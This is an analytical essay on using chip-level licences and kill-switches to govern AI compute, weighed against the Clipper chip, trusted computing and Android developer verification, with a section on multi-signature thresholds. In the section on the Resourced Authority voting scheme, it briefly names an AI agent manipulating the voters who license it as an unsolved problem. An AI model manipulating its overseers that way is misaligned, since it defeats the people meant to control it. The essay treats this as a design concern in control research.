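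Both sides had other motives. China wanted its companies to buy more Chinese chips, and Nvidia wanted to keep selling them American ones. But a foreign buyer can't easily rule out a hidden switch, and some American politicians want a publicly disclosed one. The licence that Representative Bill Foster plans to propose could stop a legal chip from working as easily as a smuggled one. Nvidia's new location checks on some foreign cloud providers don't contradict Reber's position, since the tool, as the company describes it, only reports where chips are.

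America's allies may be just as wary. Gomes cites the researcher Lennart Heim's observation that a remote off-switch could deter buyers even in allied countries. That would be bad for safety as well as for Nvidia's sales, because buyers who chose unrestricted chips from another supplier would escape the controls.

The best reply is to offer buyers something in return. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, partly in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Ansari describes Haydn Belfield's proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement on the same model. Countries that couldn't otherwise get advanced chips might well accept. But expiring licences would require a sovereign state to accept much more than inspections do, because nuclear inspectors can only report what they find in a reactor, while the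 issuers of a licence could turn off a data centre.

### What *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues

Default refusal would be particularly hard on people who study, adapt and share open-weight models, because each altered version would need its own approval. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting these models may also make the world less safe.

Most countries can't train a leading model. According to figures Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15 per cent. Elsewhere, downloading someone else's model is one of the few ways to run AI without sending data to a foreign company.

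If governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to use AI through informal channels, countries to depend more on foreign cloud services, and demand to move to suppliers outside Western rules. These changes would make the danger less visible without reducing it.

The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, or about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. This shows that some buyers evade chip controls, but not how many gave up. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. A single employee can put an organisation in that 69 per cent, so the survey doesn't measure how well the bans worked. Many such tools are hosted services, whose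 developers can monitor them and close accounts.

Displacement can defeat a restriction, depending on what share of users move to hidden channels and how much more dangerous each becomes there. If 30 per cent move and the rest stop, the restriction reduces the total danger as long as a hidden user is less than about 3.3 times as dangerous as before (1 ÷ 0.3). Gomes estimates neither the share nor the increase in danger. For open-weight models, the increase is probably small, because nobody supervises a downloaded copy anyway, but the share who move could be high among the determined users who matter most. The displacement argument is more convincing for hosted services, where a ban can push people away from a company that was watching for abuse.

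Gomes recommends putting controls into chips, starting with three rules. First, chips would keep signed records of large training runs. Second, they would check in regularly and lose some of their abilities if they didn't. Third, the most capable models would run only on approved installations, so that nobody could make unauthorised copies. Gomes writes that these rules restrict neither what people build nor how they deploy it. That is hard to reconcile with the third rule, since a model that runs only on approved installations isn't open-weight in any useful sense. The paper is therefore a good case for leaving ordinary open-weight models alone, but its proposals would restrict the most capable ones.

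### The Clipper chip

Governments and companies have tried before to build control over users into the users' own machines. In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but keep a way for the police to listen. The National Security Agency designed the encryption and kept it secret. Each chip had its own key, which the government split between an agency in the Commerce Department and another in the Treasury. Investigators with legal authority to tap a call could collect both parts of the key and decrypt the call.

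Civil liberties groups, cryptographers and much of the computer industry objected, and tens of thousands of people signed a petition. In a 1994 poll for *Time* and CNN, 80 per cent of respondents opposed the chip after pollsters explained it. Foreign customers had reason to avoid a phone whose keys the American government held. That year, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that people could use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access.

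The scheme was voluntary from the start, so nobody needed to win an exemption. In July 1994 Vice-President Al Gore offered further concessions for computer networks, including unclassified encryption and key-holders outside the government. But hardly anyone except the government bought phones with the chip, and by 1996 it no longer mattered. The government's separate restrictions on exporting strong encryption lasted until 2000, when it dropped most of them. Gomes thinks those restrictions failed because people could copy code so easily, and that model weights are more like encryption than like centrifuges.

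Clipper is a clear warning against dividing power in name only, because its two key-holders both answered to the President. It is weaker evidence that buyers would reject a controlled AI chip. Buyers in the 1990s had good alternatives, including free encryption software, while someone who needs 10,000 advanced chips today has far fewer.

### Trusted computing

The next dispute was about personal computers. In 1999 Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded an alliance to develop "trusted computing", which adds a security chip to a computer. The chip can store cryptographic keys and attest to what software the computer has started. In 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a plan to build protected areas of Windows around such a chip.

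Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, became the best-known critic of trusted computing. In a widely read FAQ, he argued that it would move control of a PC from its owner to the companies that wrote its software. A company could lock documents so that only its own programs opened them, which would make it expensive to switch to a rival. A court or government could order the company to make a banned document unreadable on every machine. Anderson thought the technology might work well, but for someone other than the PC's owner.

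Privacy advocates and free software developers joined in and won some concessions. Owners could leave the security chip switched off, and a new method of attestation let a computer prove that it had a genuine chip without revealing which one. The industry did not adopt the "owner override" proposed by EFF's Seth Schoen, which would have let owners decide what their computers attested to. Microsoft also found that software companies didn't want to rewrite their programs for Palladium, and in 2004 it largely abandoned the original plan.

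The security chip survived, and Windows began using it to protect encrypted disks in 2007. Windows 11 has officially required one since 2021. When Microsoft introduced secure boot with Windows 8 in 2012, it required makers of ordinary PCs to let owners turn the feature off, after complaints that it could lock out Linux. With Windows 10, Microsoft let manufacturers decide whether to offer that option, although most PCs still have it.

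Anderson's worst fears for the PC haven't come true, and most people whose PCs have security chips benefit from the chips. His prediction was more accurate for phones. Many banking apps won't run on a phone if attestation shows that its operating system has been modified, even if the owner made the change and it is harmless. PCs and phones use the same mechanism, but the companies that rely on it have much more say over what owners may change on phones.

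### Android's register of developers

Google's requirement that Android apps come from verified developers is the closest current precedent. Google made the decision itself and announced it in August 2025. Frey (2025) explained in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* that criminals were hiding behind anonymity to distribute fake apps, and reported over 50 times more malware from apps downloaded from the internet than from Google's store. Brazil's banking federation and ministries in Indonesia and Thailand welcomed the plan.

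Developers must provide government identification and pay a $25 fee, according to an Ars Technica report in Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026). The campaign Keep Android Open objects that they must also accept Google's terms, prove that they hold their apps' private signing key, and list all their apps' identifiers. Of the objectors, F-Droid, a non-profit store for free and open-source apps, had the most at stake. It said that it could neither force developers to register nor take over their apps' identifiers, as Neowin's *Google's shocking developer decree struggles to justify the urgent threat to F-Droid* reports. An F-Droid board member called the requirement a "choke point", according to Ticong's *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree* (2025).

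More than 40 organisations asked Google to withdraw the policy, CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google’s planned mandatory developer registration for Android* reports. A petition against it had 318,500 signatures when Cybernews' *Google faces backlash over Android lockdown plans* appeared. Google kept the policy but made exceptions:

- **Hobbyists and students.** They can share apps without a fee or government identification. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, gave a limit of 20 devices, which Google later raised to 50.
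- **Experienced users.** They can install unregistered apps through an "advanced flow", which was missing from Frey's announcement. *Google Rolling Out Android Sideloading Restrictions Globally In January 2027* describes the steps: the user changes a hidden setting, passes checks for signs of coercion by a scammer, and waits 24 hours.
- **Developers.** They can still install unregistered apps from a computer with a standard programming tool.

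The rules already apply in four countries and will extend to the rest of the world from January 2027. Google says registered apps account for over 99 per cent of installations, so most users will notice nothing. F-Droid is still operating, and *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) describes a complete rewrite of its app. F-Droid will face a harder test when the rules reach every source of apps, since the first phase covers only seven large stores, according to Forsythe. However, *Android comienza a bloquear APK no verificados en varios países* (Infobae, 2026) mentions early user reports of trouble with legitimate apps from F-Droid and GitHub, which doesn't fit Forsythe's account.

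Infobae also reports that changing an app normally changes its signature, so Android may treat a community's modified version as a different app from an unknown developer. Anyone who fine-tunes AI models would recognize this difficulty.

The exceptions are generous for now, but Google can withdraw them. Keep Android Open, quoted by Cybernews, points out that the advanced flow runs in Google Play Services, which Google can change without updating the operating system or asking the user. Google also sets rules that affect its competitors. According to Root.cz's *Google zahájil certifikaci registrovaných obchodů s aplikacemi pro Android*, Google planned to open a programme on 1 December that would let rival app stores outside the United States offer one-tap installation and automatic updates for $10,000 a year. Stores can operate without joining, but installation will be more awkward for their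 users.

The main difference between these three cases is how easily people could refuse. Customers ignored Clipper because they could buy other phones. PC owners could leave the security chip off, and many companies came to want it for their own protection. Google's Android check arrives through an update to phones people already own, and most owners won't replace their phone to avoid it. A control on AI chips would be most like the Android check if every major supplier adopted it, but more like Clipper if buyers could get unrestricted chips from a competitor.

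### Watching every program to stop one

The writer Cory Doctorow made a more general objection in a December 2011 talk and the essay that followed, *Lockdown*. A general-purpose computer can run any program written in its instructions. Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except those that a company or government dislikes. People can rewrite a forbidden program in endless ways, so the computer has to check every program its owner tries to run. The owner may want to remove the software that does this, so its designers have to hide it or make it hard to remove.

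Doctorow was writing mainly about copy protection. One of his examples was Sony BMG, which in 2005 sold music CDs that secretly installed software on customers' computers to limit copying. The software hid itself, and malware written by others could use it to hide too. In an essay on AI chips, the security engineer Rohlf (2024) calls governance through hardware "conceptually very similar" to this kind of copy protection.

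Doctorow is right that a machine can't block one program without examining the others, but it can examine them without reporting them to anyone. A chip could compare a file's hash with an approved list, refuse the file if the hash wasn't on it, and keep no record.

The objection is harder to answer when somebody can change the rules remotely. A chip that checks files privately today could start reporting them after an update, and its owner might be unable to refuse the update or even read it. Hundreds of millions of people accept computers that run only approved programs, such as iPhones and games consoles. But they can buy a different computer for everything else, and a rule covering every capable chip would take that choice away.

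### Open designs, logs and appeals

Supporters of chip controls have proposed several safeguards against abuse. The simplest is to publish the design, as Petrie and colleagues want to do for their flexHEG device. Independent engineers could then look for hidden off-switches of the kind the CAC suspected, and buyers could take apart a sample of chips to check that the factory had followed the design. This is a good answer to fears of a secret switch, but it doesn't help with a known one, because a buyer who can read exactly how the licence works still depends on whoever issues it.

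Gomes proposes recording every licence and refusal in public logs that nobody can secretly alter. Under the proposal, the rules would lapse unless lawmakers renewed them. Civil society groups would have seats in the oversight body, access to the logs and the right to challenge decisions before an independent panel. The logs would make it much harder to quietly refuse an opponent a licence. They would also need to include the reasons for each refusal, because otherwise an unfair refusal would look the same as a fair one.

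An appeal protects an owner only if it is decided quickly. Suppose licences last seven days and an appeal takes 30. If the authority wrongly refuses to renew a licence, the owner's system will be shut down for 23 days or more before the appeal succeeds, long enough to ruin a small company or silence a campaign before an election. The authority could extend the licence until the appeal ends, but then the owner of a dangerous system could keep it running for a month just by appealing. A sensible compromise would be to stop a system immediately only on evidence of severe danger, hold a hearing within days, and compensate the owner if the authority was wrong.

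### Five signatures

The most important safeguard is to require several parties to agree. With multi-signature licensing, each party holds a private key, and the chip accepts a licence only when enough parties have signed it. Gomes, following *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compares this to the coded locks on nuclear weapons, which can require more than one authorised person to act. For flexHEG, the key-holders could range from the chip's owner alone to a group of states.

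Suppose five governments hold the keys used to sign chip licences, and chips stop working unless their licences are regularly renewed. If all five must sign, any one of them can stop all the chips, or only those in a rival's data centre, by refusing to sign. If three signatures are enough, no single government can do either, but any three can cut off the other two while keeping their own chips running. They can also approve a system that the other two consider dangerous.

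The table shows how the choice of rule affects the chances of refusing a safe system and of approving a dangerous one, if each government has a 10 per cent chance of making each mistake, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Fewest governments that can block a system | Chance of refusing a safe system | Chance of approving a dangerous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
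| 4 | 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Who holds the keys matters at least as much as how many signatures the chip requires. Requiring three signatures seems the obvious choice only if the governments are independent. If three of them are allies who always vote together, they decide every case, and the chance of each mistake rises from 0.9 to 10 per cent. Clipper had an extreme form of this weakness, because both of its key-holders had the same employer.

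The effect reverses if chips run by default and signatures are needed only to stop them. Requiring all five signatures would protect owners well against abuse, but one government could shield an ally's dangerous project by refusing to sign. Requiring only one would make emergency action easy but would let any member shut down any owner's chips. No threshold avoids both abuse and deadlock, so designers have to choose which to risk more. They might reasonably choose differently for a hospital's computers than for an experimental model.

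*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) would give the decision to the people whom an AI agent affects. Supporters and objectors spend voting credits, and each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, so the number of contributors matters more than how much each one spends. Five supporters who spend 4 credits each score (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)², or 100. One objector who spends 36 credits scores 6², or 36, and loses despite spending more than the five supporters combined. A successful vote releases a signed licence for a limited amount of computing. An agent needs a wider margin to start than to continue, and a minimum level of support in either case.

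The method depends on knowing that each voter is a different person. If the objector posed as nine people who spent 4 credits each, the score would be 18², or 324, and the agent would stop. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents this. They regard manipulation of the voters by the agent as the main unsolved problem. They also exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm, where an outside safety limit has to override any vote. Their scheme might suit an agent that runs a city's services, but it isn't meant for a model that could help someone make a virus.

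### Buterin's all-or-nothing licence

In *d/acc: one year later*, a January 2025 essay, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a different answer to selective abuse. He would first try making AI users, developers and owners liable for harm. In case that wasn't enough, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to gain time in an emergency. Large-scale AI hardware would contain a security chip that needed a signature every week from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.

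The signatures would be the same for every device, so nobody could renew an ally's chips while refusing an enemy's. Every week, all the chips would stop unless all three bodies signed. A government that controlled one of the bodies could stop its rivals' AI only by stopping its own as well.

That is a strong deterrent against abuse, but it would deter the United States more than China. On the figures Gomes cites, the United States would lose about five times as much computing power as China in a worldwide stop, so the threat of one would be more useful to China. Requiring all three signatures also makes accidental stops more likely. If each body independently failed to sign one week in a thousand, the chance of at least one worldwide stop in a year would be about 14 per cent (1 − 0.999^156). Longer licences or a grace period would reduce that risk but slow the response in an emergency.

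Buterin's scheme makes selective refusal impossible. This protects people from being singled out, but it also means the scheme can't enforce an approved list, which requires chips to run some models and refuse others. Any authority that can make chips refuse selectively can also misuse that power, so default refusal would have to rely on the weaker safeguards of divided keys, public logs and fast appeals.
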